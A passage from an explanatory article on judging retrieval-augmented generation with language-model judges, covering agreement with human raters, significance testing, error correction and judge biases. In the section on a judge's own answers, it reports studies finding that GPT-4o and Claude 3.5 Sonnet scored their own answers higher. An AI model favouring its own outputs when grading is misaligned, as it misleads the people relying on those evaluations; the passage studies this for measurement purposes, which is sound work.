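GPT-4o also barely distinguished between the qualities. Its verdicts on each quality correlated with its verdicts on the others at an average of 0.64 to 0.86, compared with 0.28 to 0.43 for people. The figures for people are Kendall's τ, which tends to be lower than the Spearman's ρ used for GPT-4o, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-4o seems to have applied one general preference to every question. That preference didn't match people's general preference either, since alpha for overall quality was only 0.06 or 0.09.

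#### Why 0.48 and 0.16 are not comparable

These figures cover different pairs of answers, so they don't show that BLEU agreed with people three times as well as GPT-4o did. BLEU's 0.48 comes from the best and worst of five answers, which should be fairly easy to tell apart, while GPT-4o's alpha includes pairs of similar quality. For about a fifth of all pairs, the crowd workers had no majority on most of the qualities they were judging, and a small group of experts who checked 30 such pairs hardly agreed with each other either.

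BLEU also had the answer that people ranked first as its reference, while GPT-4o had no example of what people liked.

Neutral verdicts also affect the statistics differently. On six of the seven qualities, a worker could call a pair neutral. If GPT-4o chose neutral less often than people did, alpha would count every such case as a disagreement, even if GPT-4o ordered all the other pairs correctly. A rank correlation between BLEU scores and human rankings doesn't depend on how often anyone chooses neutral.

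For overall quality, a rough conversion is possible because workers had to choose one of the two answers. If both labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and alpha is approximately

α = 2p − 1,

where p is the share of pairs on which two raters agree. GPT-4o's values of 0.06 and 0.09 then mean that it matched people on about 53% to 55% of pairs. BLEU's correlation for overall quality across all five answers was 0.27, which corresponds to roughly 60% of pairs in the right order. BLEU may therefore have been slightly better than GPT-4o in this test, although it needed people to choose its reference first. Neither was far above the 50% expected from guessing.

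### How good is the human yardstick?

GPT-4o may have done poorly in CrowdRAG-25 partly because the crowd workers often disagreed with each other. Their average alpha was only 0.19 before Gienapp and colleagues removed the judgments of the least reliable quarter or so, and 0.41 afterwards. On overall quality, alpha was 0.17 before the removal. By the same conversion, two workers would have chosen the same answer in about 58% of cases, not much more than GPT-4o's 53% to 55%.

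This comparison favors GPT-4o, because its alpha measures agreement with combined labels that gave more weight to reliable workers. Those labels should be easier to match than one random worker's choices. Still, GPT-4o failed more clearly on some qualities than on others. On stylistic coherence, its agreement with the combined labels (0.13 or 0.14) was slightly above the agreement between workers (0.11). On depth of coverage, agreement between workers was 0.28, while GPT-4o's agreement with the combined labels was about zero.

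In other studies, the raters agreed well with each other, but the rating procedure may have favoured the method under test. Ru and colleagues showed their annotators critiques in which GPT-4 had compared each answer with the reference answer. RAGChecker makes the same comparison, so annotators who relied on the critiques would tend to agree with it. BLEU also uses the reference, but it measures how closely the wording matches, while the critiques point out wrong and missing facts.

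Q-CARE has a similar advantage. The study's raters labelled which claims addressed which sub-questions and which passages supported which claims, and their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between 0.80 and 0.89. But Choi and colleagues calculated the human scores from these labels with Q-CARE's own formulas. A rival metric that defines completeness by a reference answer could be accurate by its own definition and still correlate poorly with the human scores.

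Choi and colleagues also ran a fairer test of Q-CARE, using human ratings collected for another purpose. The ratings came from four datasets in MTRAG, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations with RAG systems. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, Q-CARE's Spearman's ρ with the human faithfulness scores was between 0.56 and 0.73, compared with 0.33 to 0.52 for ROUGE-L. On completeness, Q-CARE beat ROUGE-L on three of the four datasets and was slightly behind on the other. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from being tested on ratings that favour it.

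In the same results, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, correlated better with people's ratings than a baseline labelled "RB_llm", apparently a judge-based score. It did so on all four datasets, for both faithfulness and completeness. RB_llm's correlations on faithfulness were only 0.07 to 0.33. ROUGE-L's lead is surprising, because word overlap should be weakest on long conversational answers.

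### Combining several metrics

Combining judges with overlap metrics could be more accurate than using either alone if they make different mistakes. Malin and colleagues argue that judges tend to accept too many answers, while exact and lexical matching reject too many. They trained an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a learned contribution from each metric, to predict the human ratings. Its inputs included judge scores, ROUGE, BERTScore, matching, and metrics that turn each text into a graph of who did what and compare the graphs.

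| Task | Best single metric | Combined metric |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The gain looks substantial on long answers but is negligible on short answers and summaries. Even the large gain is uncertain, because the combined and single metrics apparently weren't tested on the same set of answers. Malin and colleagues tested the combined metric on answers held back from training, but the figures for the single metrics match those for the whole set of rated answers. The held-back set must also be small, since each task had only about 100 human judgments to divide between training and testing.

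The weights are hard to interpret. Graph metrics received the largest share on three of the four tasks, although none of them correlated above 0.26 with the human ratings on its own. They may contain information that the other metrics miss, or their small contributions may add up because there were many of them. On short answers, for example, there were twelve graph scores and only two judge scores.

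For a more convincing test, a developer can have people rate several hundred answers, fit the combined metric on some of them, and compare it with the best single judge on the rest. All answers to the same question should go in the same group, or the combined metric could benefit from having learned which questions are easy.

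## How is significance tested across samples?

On 280 pairs of answers, RAGChecker's correlation with people's correctness preferences was 0.50 and BLEU's was 0.39. Another 280 pairs would have given somewhat different figures, and BLEU might even have had the higher correlation. Significance tests and confidence intervals show how much chance alone could change such results.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis, such as "the two scores are unrelated", were true. By convention, a result is called significant if p is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Each test is designed for one specific question, but papers sometimes use its result to support a different claim.

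### Is the correlation different from zero?

The usual test for Pearson's r calculates

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)),

where n is the number of answers. The further t is from 0, the smaller the p-value. For r = 0.5 and 96 answers, the number in Brabant's telecoms study, t is 5.6 and p is about 0.0000002.

A permutation test can also check whether a correlation is significant. The evaluator randomly shuffles the judge's scores among the answers, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as far from 0 as the real one. In the earlier example with five answers, the judge's ranks were 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, and Spearman's ρ was 0.90. Five answers have only 120 possible orders, and 10 of them give a ρ of at least 0.90 or at most −0.90. So p is 10/120, or 0.083, and even this high correlation isn't significant.

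An interval is more useful than either test because it shows how strong the relation might be. Fisher's method converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts both ends back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

interval for z: z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.5 and n = 96, z is 0.549 and the margin is 0.203, which gives an interval for r from about 0.33 to 0.64. With only 96 answers, we can't tell whether the metric's true correlation is 0.33 or 0.64, and it would be much more useful at 0.64.

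A tiny p-value is evidence only that some correlation exists, however weak. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to change single facts stored in a language model. People and a judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, both graded 100 of the changed models' answers for factuality. Their grades correlated at r = 0.88 (Fisher interval about 0.83 to 0.92), with a p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴, and the paper cites the tiny p-values as proof that the judge is reliable. The correlation is good evidence for the judge, but the p-value adds almost nothing. In BenGER, BLEU's correlation with the judge on short legal questions was only 0.13, but the same formula gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵ because the sample had 6,365 answers.

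The 0.88 may also be partly due to how widely the answers varied in quality. In one of the study's set-ups, the judge gave 57% of answers the top grade and 24% the lowest.

### Does a judge agree with people better than BLEU does?

It isn't enough to check whether the intervals for the two correlations overlap. Both correlations use the same human ratings of the same answers, so their errors are related. Williams' test allows for this. Let a and b again be the judge's and BLEU's correlations with people, and c their correlation with each other. Then

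t = (a − b) × √( (n − 1)(1 + c) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (1 − c)³(a + b)²/4) )

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc.

For RAGChecker and BLEU on correctness, a is 0.497, b is 0.389 and n is 280. With that many pairs, t has to exceed 1.97 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, but its value depends on c:

| Correlation between RAGChecker and BLEU (c) | t | p, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
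| 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.02 |

The t value rises with c because two metrics that move together share much of their sampling error, which cancels out of the difference. RAGChecker's lead is significant if c is above about 0.44. Ru and colleagues call RAGChecker's correlations "significantly better" than those of other metrics, but they give no test with the results, and their full list of correlations doesn't include c. Anyone with the scores for the 280 pairs could calculate c quickly.

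A one-sided test, which checks only whether RAGChecker is better, requires a t of just 1.65, and all three rows would pass. This test is legitimate only if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data. For overall quality, where the correlations were 0.62 and 0.35, t is above 4 for any c of 0 or more, so the difference is significant with either test.

The test also wrongly assumes that the 280 pairs are independent. They come from only eight systems, each of which appears in 70 pairs, so one system's tendency to write long answers could affect a quarter of the data. If this overlap reduced the effective sample size from 280 to 140, even the highest t in the table would drop to about 1.6.

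#### Alternatives to Williams' test

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, recommend a permutation test instead, because Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores. It works as follows:

1. Put both metrics' scores on the same scale.
2. For each answer, swap the two metrics' scores with a probability of one half.
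3. Recalculate both correlations with people and the difference between them.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is larger than the real one.

In a simulation, Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE with a weakened version that scored using only a random part of each summary's words. A good significance test should detect that the full version is better. The permutation test did so most often, and Williams' test almost never did. The paired bootstrap draws new samples from the data and compares both correlations in each. Its detection rate fell between the other two for individual summaries, but it almost never detected the difference for whole systems.

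Williams' test has low statistical power when metrics correlate only modestly with human judgments. For a set of translation metrics whose correlations averaged 0.9, 81 of 231 comparisons were significant. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the average to 0.6, only three were. RAG metrics mostly have correlations of 0.6 or lower, so a non-significant result from a few systems is weak evidence that two metrics perform equally well.

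Part of the permutation test's apparent advantage may not be real, though. The simulation measured how often each test found a real difference. It didn't include two dissimilar metrics that match human judgments equally well, so it doesn't show how often the permutation test finds a difference that doesn't exist.

### When answers are not independent

All the formulas so far assume that each answer is independent, but answers in RAG evaluations usually come in groups. Twelve systems may answer the same question, or ten questions may concern the same insurance policy. If the retriever handles that policy badly, all ten answers will be worse, and the tenth failure adds little information beyond the first.

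If each group has m members whose scores correlate at k with each other, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)k)

independent answers when estimating an average. With ten questions on each of 100 documents and k = 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 182.

A standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how the standard error changes when the calculation accounts for related questions, using real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.34 when questions about the same passage were grouped. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, grouping the versions of each problem nearly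 doubled the standard error.

The BenGER correlation of 0.13 is a similar case because 12 models answered each of 531 questions. Counting the 12 answers to each question as one would raise p from about 10⁻²⁵ to about 0.003, which is still significant.

#### Resampling by question and by system

For a correlation over several systems, the bootstrap is the simplest way to account for the grouping of scores by system or question. The evaluator arranges the scores in a table with one row per system and one column per question, draws rows or columns at random with replacement, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

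The meaning of the confidence interval depends on whether the evaluator resamples questions, systems, or both. Resampling only questions shows how the result might change with new questions for the same systems, while resampling only systems shows how it might change with new systems on the same questions. To claim that a judge will rank future systems on future questions, the evaluator has to resample both.

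Deutsch and colleagues tested these options on three sets of human-rated summaries. They repeatedly split the systems and the source texts in half, calculated a 95% confidence interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table gives the range over the three datasets.

| Method | System-level correlation | Within-text correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72–87% | 100% |
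| Draw systems only | 76–81% | 72–73% |
| Draw source texts only | 58–70% | 62–73% |
| Draw both | 82–98% | 88–93% |

They conclude that drawing both is best, but their 95% target is too high. The correlation in the second half has its own sampling error, so a correct 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time. By that standard, drawing both gives intervals that are often somewhat too wide, and Fisher's formula does reasonably well at the system level. Drawing only source texts still gives intervals that are clearly too narrow.

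Properly computed confidence intervals are often very wide. With 16 summarization systems and 100 articles, the 95% interval for the system-level τ between ROUGE-2 and human judgments ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 might therefore misorder anywhere from about one in ten to just over half of all system pairs. With 58 systems on another dataset, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74. A study with six RAG systems provides little evidence of how well a judge would rank a seventh, however many questions it uses.

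### Is one system better than another?

Choosing between two existing systems is easier, because the systems are fixed and only the questions vary. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of system A's answers and 64% of system B's on the same 200 questions. If we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of 9 points, so it isn't significant.

That calculation ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. Suppose that both succeeded on 122 questions and both failed on 54. They then differed on only 24 questions, of which A won 18 and B won 6. The standard error of the average difference is

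SE = √(V / n),

where V is the variance of the difference on each question, here 0.116. This gives 2.4 points, so the interval for A's lead is about 1 to 11 points and the difference is significant. Miller calls this reduction in error "free", since it requires no new data.

A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval. Thousands of times, it draws 200 questions with replacement, keeps both systems' scores for each question together, and calculates the difference in averages. Miller considers this unnecessary for plain averages over many questions, but it helps with scores such as BLEU over a whole test set, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

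The same arithmetic shows how many questions a test needs. To detect a true difference of δ four times out of five at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × V / δ².

When V is 0.116, a study needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference. Many RAG studies use only about 100, which is enough to reliably detect differences of about 10 points or more.

#### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

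Judges often give grades on a short scale, such as 1 to 4, with most answers at one end. For such data, many evaluators prefer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences instead of averaging them. Suppose that, on a wider scale, system A's scores minus system B's on six questions are 30, 20, 12, 8, −5 and 0. The test drops the 0 and ranks the others by size, ignoring the sign, so 5 gets rank 1 and 30 gets rank 5. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 14, and the one negative difference has rank 1.

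If the systems were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Four of them are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so p is 4/32, or 0.125. With only five non-zero differences, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.06, even if one system wins every time.

#### Many tests at once

A study that compares two systems on six qualities runs six tests. If the systems were identical and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 here. This stricter threshold also misses many real differences.

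The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among a study's significant results. The study sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, and so are all smaller ones. For the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040, 0.20 and 0.60, the thresholds are 0.008, 0.017, 0.025, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Only the first would be significant under Bonferroni, and the first four would be without correction.

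#### Two legal RAG systems

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, used both methods to compare two legal research systems at Bloomberg on 117 queries based on real use. System A combined the keyword retriever BM25 with an open-source model. System B had better retrieval and used GPT-4 to write the answers. They had GPT-4o grade every answer ten times and used the majority grade.

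| Quality | Better system | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | B | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Relevance | B | 0.036 |
| Correctness | B | below 0.05 |
| Readability | A | 0.020 |
| Extrinsic hallucinations | A | 0.020 |
| Inaccurate hallucinations | Neither | above 0.05 |

Pradhan and colleagues don't publish the average scores, citing confidentiality. The p-values therefore show which differences are unlikely to be chance but not how large they are. The p-value for completeness could be as small as it is only if GPT-4o rated B's answer more complete on more than half of the 117 queries. The evidence for differences in relevance, readability and extrinsic hallucinations is much weaker, and those differences could be too small for a customer to notice.

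These p-values account for random variation in which queries were sampled, but not for GPT-4o's mistakes. In a separate check of search relevance, GPT-4o gave the same grade as people 56% of the time. If GPT-4o systematically mistakes long answers for complete ones, adding another 117 queries would lead to the same wrong conclusion with an even smaller p-value.

### Repeated runs and more questions

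Repeated runs average out the randomness in a judge's grades and in a system's answers. If an evaluator averages K runs on each of n questions, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n.

More runs per question reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference between two systems that a test could reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one run per question to 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6 points, the same as using four times as many questions with one run each.

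Treating ten grades for each of 117 answers as 1,170 independent observations makes the confidence interval much too narrow. Taking the majority or average grade for each answer, as in the legal study, avoids this error.

Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks its most likely output, doesn't solve the problem either. A judge that would accept a borderline answer on 60% of runs accepts it every time at temperature 0, which looks more certain but is less informative. Miller advises against lowering the temperature of a model under test just to reduce variance, partly because this can shift the average score. For a judge that answers only yes or no, an evaluator can use the probability the judge assigns to "yes" as the score, which removes the randomness without repeated runs.

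*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that papers state which kinds of randomness an interval covers, such as the choice of test questions, repeated judge runs or the sample of human labels. Two intervals of the same width can mean different things if they cover different kinds of randomness.

### How should the judge's own errors count?

Suppose a judge accepts 57% of a system's answers. To estimate how many are really correct, an evaluator needs to know how often the judge is wrong. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge should accept

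p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after a 1978 method, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026), gpt-4o-mini judged three models' answers to 10,000 questions that require combining two Wikipedia passages. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference answer. For one model, Apertus, the judge accepted 57% of all answers, including 88% of the correct ones and 43% of the incorrect ones. The corrected estimate of Apertus's accuracy is (0.57 − 0.43) / (0.88 − 0.43), or 31%.

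| Model | Judge accepts | Of correct answers | Of incorrect answers | Corrected estimate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 94% | 32% | 32% | 32.9% |
| Gemma3 12B | 55% | 93% | 38% | 31% | 31.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 57% | 88% | 43% | 31% | 30.4% |

The estimates in the table are calculated from the paper's rounded rates. The last column comes from the paper's main results with a retriever that combines keywords and embeddings. The paper's table of judge error rates instead lists 21% for all three models, which looks like a mistake.

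The judge's raw acceptance rates rank the three models in the reverse of their exact-match order. Qwen declined to answer 38% of the questions, and "I do not know" is easy for a judge to reject, which may be why the judge wrongly accepted fewer of Qwen's failures. The correction restores Qwen's lead because it uses separate error rates for each model. Applying one set of rates to all three could not have changed their order, and applying Qwen's rates to Apertus would have put it at 40%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against sharing error rates between models without justification, and notes that when models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better.

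#### The cost of the correction

The correction makes the estimate less biased but more uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calculates intervals that account for uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labeled sample used to estimate the judge's error rates. For Apertus, suppose people label 200 answers and the judge labels another 5,000. If the 200 human labels are used only to estimate q₀ and q₁, the 31% estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points. Adding the 5,000 judge labels this way makes the estimate less precise because the formula divides every error by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is only 0.45 here.

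*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same weakness in its own tests, with a judge for which that figure was about 0.44. Its alternative learns how the judge's numerical scores translate into human labels, and it needed far fewer labels for the same precision. But it was off by as much as 14 points when the share of correct answers differed between the labelled sample and the test data, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within one point on average. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore safer if people labelled an unrepresentative sample, such as answers that customers had complained about.

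#### Prediction-powered inference

If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test, an evaluator can use prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average score over all the answers and corrects it by the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labelled ones.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 5,000 answers. On a labelled sample of 150, it accepts 82% and people accept 70%. Subtracting that 12-point difference from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 68%. If the judge wrongly accepted 21 of the 150 answers and wrongly rejected 3, the margin of error is about 6.2 points, compared with 7.3 from the 150 human labels alone. If the judge and people had disagreed on only 8 answers, the margin would be 3.8 points.

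*ARES* (2023), which introduced the toolkit of that name, uses this method to calculate 95% intervals for RAG systems, then ranks the systems by the midpoints of their intervals. This gives a ranking even when the intervals overlap almost completely. An evaluator who wants to know whether one system beats the next should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores.

How much a judge can narrow the confidence interval depends on r, the item-level correlation between its scores and human labels. With the best possible weighting and unlimited judge labels, the margin of error shrinks to √(1 − r²) times its size with human labels alone. A judge with r = 0.5 makes the interval 13% shorter. Halving the interval requires r = 0.87, which few of the judges in the studies above reach.

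#### A Bayesian model of the whole system

Von Däniken and colleagues combine human and judge labels in a single statistical model. For each question, the model includes whether the retriever found all the necessary passages, whether the system declined to answer, and whether the answer was correct. It treats the judge's verdicts as noisy observations whose error rates can differ for each combination of these outcomes. The researchers start from neutral assumptions about all the unknown rates and use the data to infer which values are plausible.

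Adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 fully labelled Apertus answers narrowed the 95% interval for the share of correct answers from 12.5 to 11.5 points and hardly changed the average error of the estimate. This is about what the formula above predicts, since the judge's error rates imply an r of only about 0.42.

The "human" labels in this experiment came from an exact match that counted differences in capitals or articles as errors, and gpt-4o-mini never saw the reference answer when judging. It accepted 43% of the answers labeled incorrect, but some of those were probably right and just worded differently, so this rate doesn't show that it was simply a bad judge. The experiment does show that judge labels add little when the judge and the human standard measure different things.

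The model also helps show which human labels are worth paying for. Von Däniken and colleagues count a system as well behaved if it answers correctly when retrieval succeeds and declines to answer when retrieval fails. On questions that people had typed into Google, three systems each answered about 24% correctly, but they behaved well on 16%, 41% and 50%. For estimating good behaviour, labels for retrieval success alone provided 58% to 66% of the information in a full set of labels, while labels for answer correctness alone provided 29% to 41%. The retrieval labels were almost useless for estimating the share of correct answers.

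## Why does the same answer get different scores from different judges?

Two judges can disagree about the same answer even when given the same source. When Priyanka and colleagues compared their two judges with their own manual check, each judge had flagged 11 of T5-large's 14 faulty texts, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had also flagged 10 sound texts and GLM-5.3-Flash only 3. On Nemotron's texts, DeepSeek raised six flags and GLM two, and only one of the eight flags was correct.

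Some of the variation between judges comes from the models themselves, but a good deal comes from the prompt, the text the judge is given, and the software that turns its reply into a number. Most of the disagreement came from false alarms. Priyanka and colleagues advise comparing rankings and differences across judges, but not absolute scores.

### A new judge model or version

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had 11 language models grade nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. People agree almost perfectly on this task, so differences between the judges are mostly the judges' own errors. The study describes each judge by two numbers. The judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c, and in the remaining cases it calls the answer correct with probability P_+. If a share θ of the answers is really correct, the judge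 should report

score = θ × P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+.

The last column applies this formula to a system that answers 60% of questions correctly.

| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 61% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 64% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 73% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B are equally accurate by this measure, but they would give different scores because Llama-3 accepts more borderline answers.

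A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges in July 2026, with GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for comparison. On three datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers. The pairs in LLMBar are designed to mislead, while those in PandaLM and Chatbot Arena are more ordinary. On the fourth dataset, Judge's Verdict, the judge grades 200 single answers on a three-level scale. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human labels.

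| Judge | LLMBar | PandaLM | Chatbot Arena | Judge's Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.3% | 77.9% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 76.9% | 68.8% | 53.0% |
| Best judge tested | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

The larger Qwen3 model has almost 19 times as many parameters as the smaller one. It did much better on the misleading pairs and somewhat better on Chatbot Arena, but no better on the other two datasets. Accuracy on the misleading pairs changed by at most 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next, and none of the differences was significant.

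Two equally accurate judges can still disagree. If each is right on 86% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 28% of them if they err on different ones. A developer who wants to change judges should therefore first grade the same set of old answers with both. If the new judge scores them four points higher on average, a four-point rise in a system's score after the switch is not evidence that the system improved.

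### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

Some evaluators take the majority verdict of several judges. If five judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But judges tend to fail on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of those 51 items, the judges wrongly found a contradiction. This tendency would lower a faithful answer's score with the whole panel.

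If the errors of k judges correlate at ρ on average, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This is the same formula as for answers that come in groups. With nine judges and ρ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten open-weight models at 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.21. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 2.6 for the first panel and 4.9 for the second.

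Repeated votes from one model add even less. Yang and colleagues found that the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes on LLMBar correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. A majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Combining different model families also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the shared errors were not explained by model family, prompt style or training seed. An evaluator can measure the error correlation ρ on a sample with human labels before paying for a panel.

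### Order, wording and layout

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the verdict. Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in the LLMBar benchmark and found that Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice in 32% of cases and the MiniMax models in 12% to 15%. The newest MiniMax model, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its choices, so the problem didn't disappear with newer releases. The usual remedy is to run both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls, and count a changed choice as a tie.

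Order can matter in single ratings too. In the trivia study, when a question had several acceptable reference answers, listing them in a different order changed some verdicts, mainly those of small judges. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues also compared short prompts of about 50 tokens with detailed guidelines of up to 301. With the detailed guidelines, GPT-4 Turbo and the two largest Llama 3 models agreed with people slightly more, but the other judges agreed less.

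The same study tested the judges on answers whose correct grade was obvious. Some judges rejected answers copied word for word from the reference, and Llama-2 70B often accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. A developer can run this test in minutes before trusting a new judge.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that tests judges by making small changes to their input. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on three datasets, none of which involves RAG. PERSUADE contains student essays graded from 1 to 6, while HarmBench and FORTRESS mostly need yes-or-no verdicts about harmful content. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected grade, averaged over the four models.

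| Change to the text | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated copies | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Three layout changes, such as extra spaces | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes affect judges more than wording changes do, but their evidence is weak. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more harm, and on PERSUADE the judges did no better on unchanged copies than on essays with a new layout. Each test had only about ten items per judge, so one item could move a judge's result by ten points. The results suggest that a six-point scale leaves more room for inconsistency than a yes-or-no verdict.

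Extra words around a correct answer may also lower its score. The judge gave the lowest grade to a correct answer to the German question about dragons. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* suggests that an added introductory sentence may have triggered the judge's check for contradictions.

### A judge's own answers

A judge may give its own answers higher scores because it favours them or because they are better. *Play Favorites* uses human ratings to separate these explanations. Its regression, slightly simplified, is

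judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it) + error.

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human score, γ is the bonus for its own answers, and λ is the bonus for answers from the same model family. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the judge's usual level is 0. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives another company's answer 0.40 and its own answer 0.65.

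The study covers 5,364 answers from nine models. Three people rated each answer on six qualities. In judgments collected in November 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness.

The bias was small, but so were the differences between the models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the bias. Using a judge from either model's family could therefore determine which one ranked first.

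Noisy human ratings can make this bias look larger than it is. If a judge's own answers really are better but the ratings only partly reflect that, the regression counts the rest of the difference as favouritism. This is a concern here because the raters' agreement on faithfulness was low (alpha 0.15), but the main pattern held when other models' scores replaced the human ones.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the systems being tested. When that isn't possible, *Play Favorites* recommends subtracting the estimated bias or, if there are no human ratings, using judges from several families.

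### Longer answers

Judges in the same study gave longer answers higher scores, but the association almost disappeared once the regression accounted for the human ratings. Either the longer answers were better, or length raised the human ratings as much as it raised the judges' scores.

Padding an answer with text that adds nothing tests for length bias more directly. When Yang and colleagues did this on LLMBar, the rate of length bias was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges show much less of this bias, but they still show some.

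More detailed grading criteria can increase a judge's bias towards longer text. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries. Padding one summary moved 4% to 11% of verdicts in its favour with a simple prompt, and 9% to 14% when the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. The added criteria may give a judge more ways to justify choosing the longer summary.

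### Explanations written to fit the verdict

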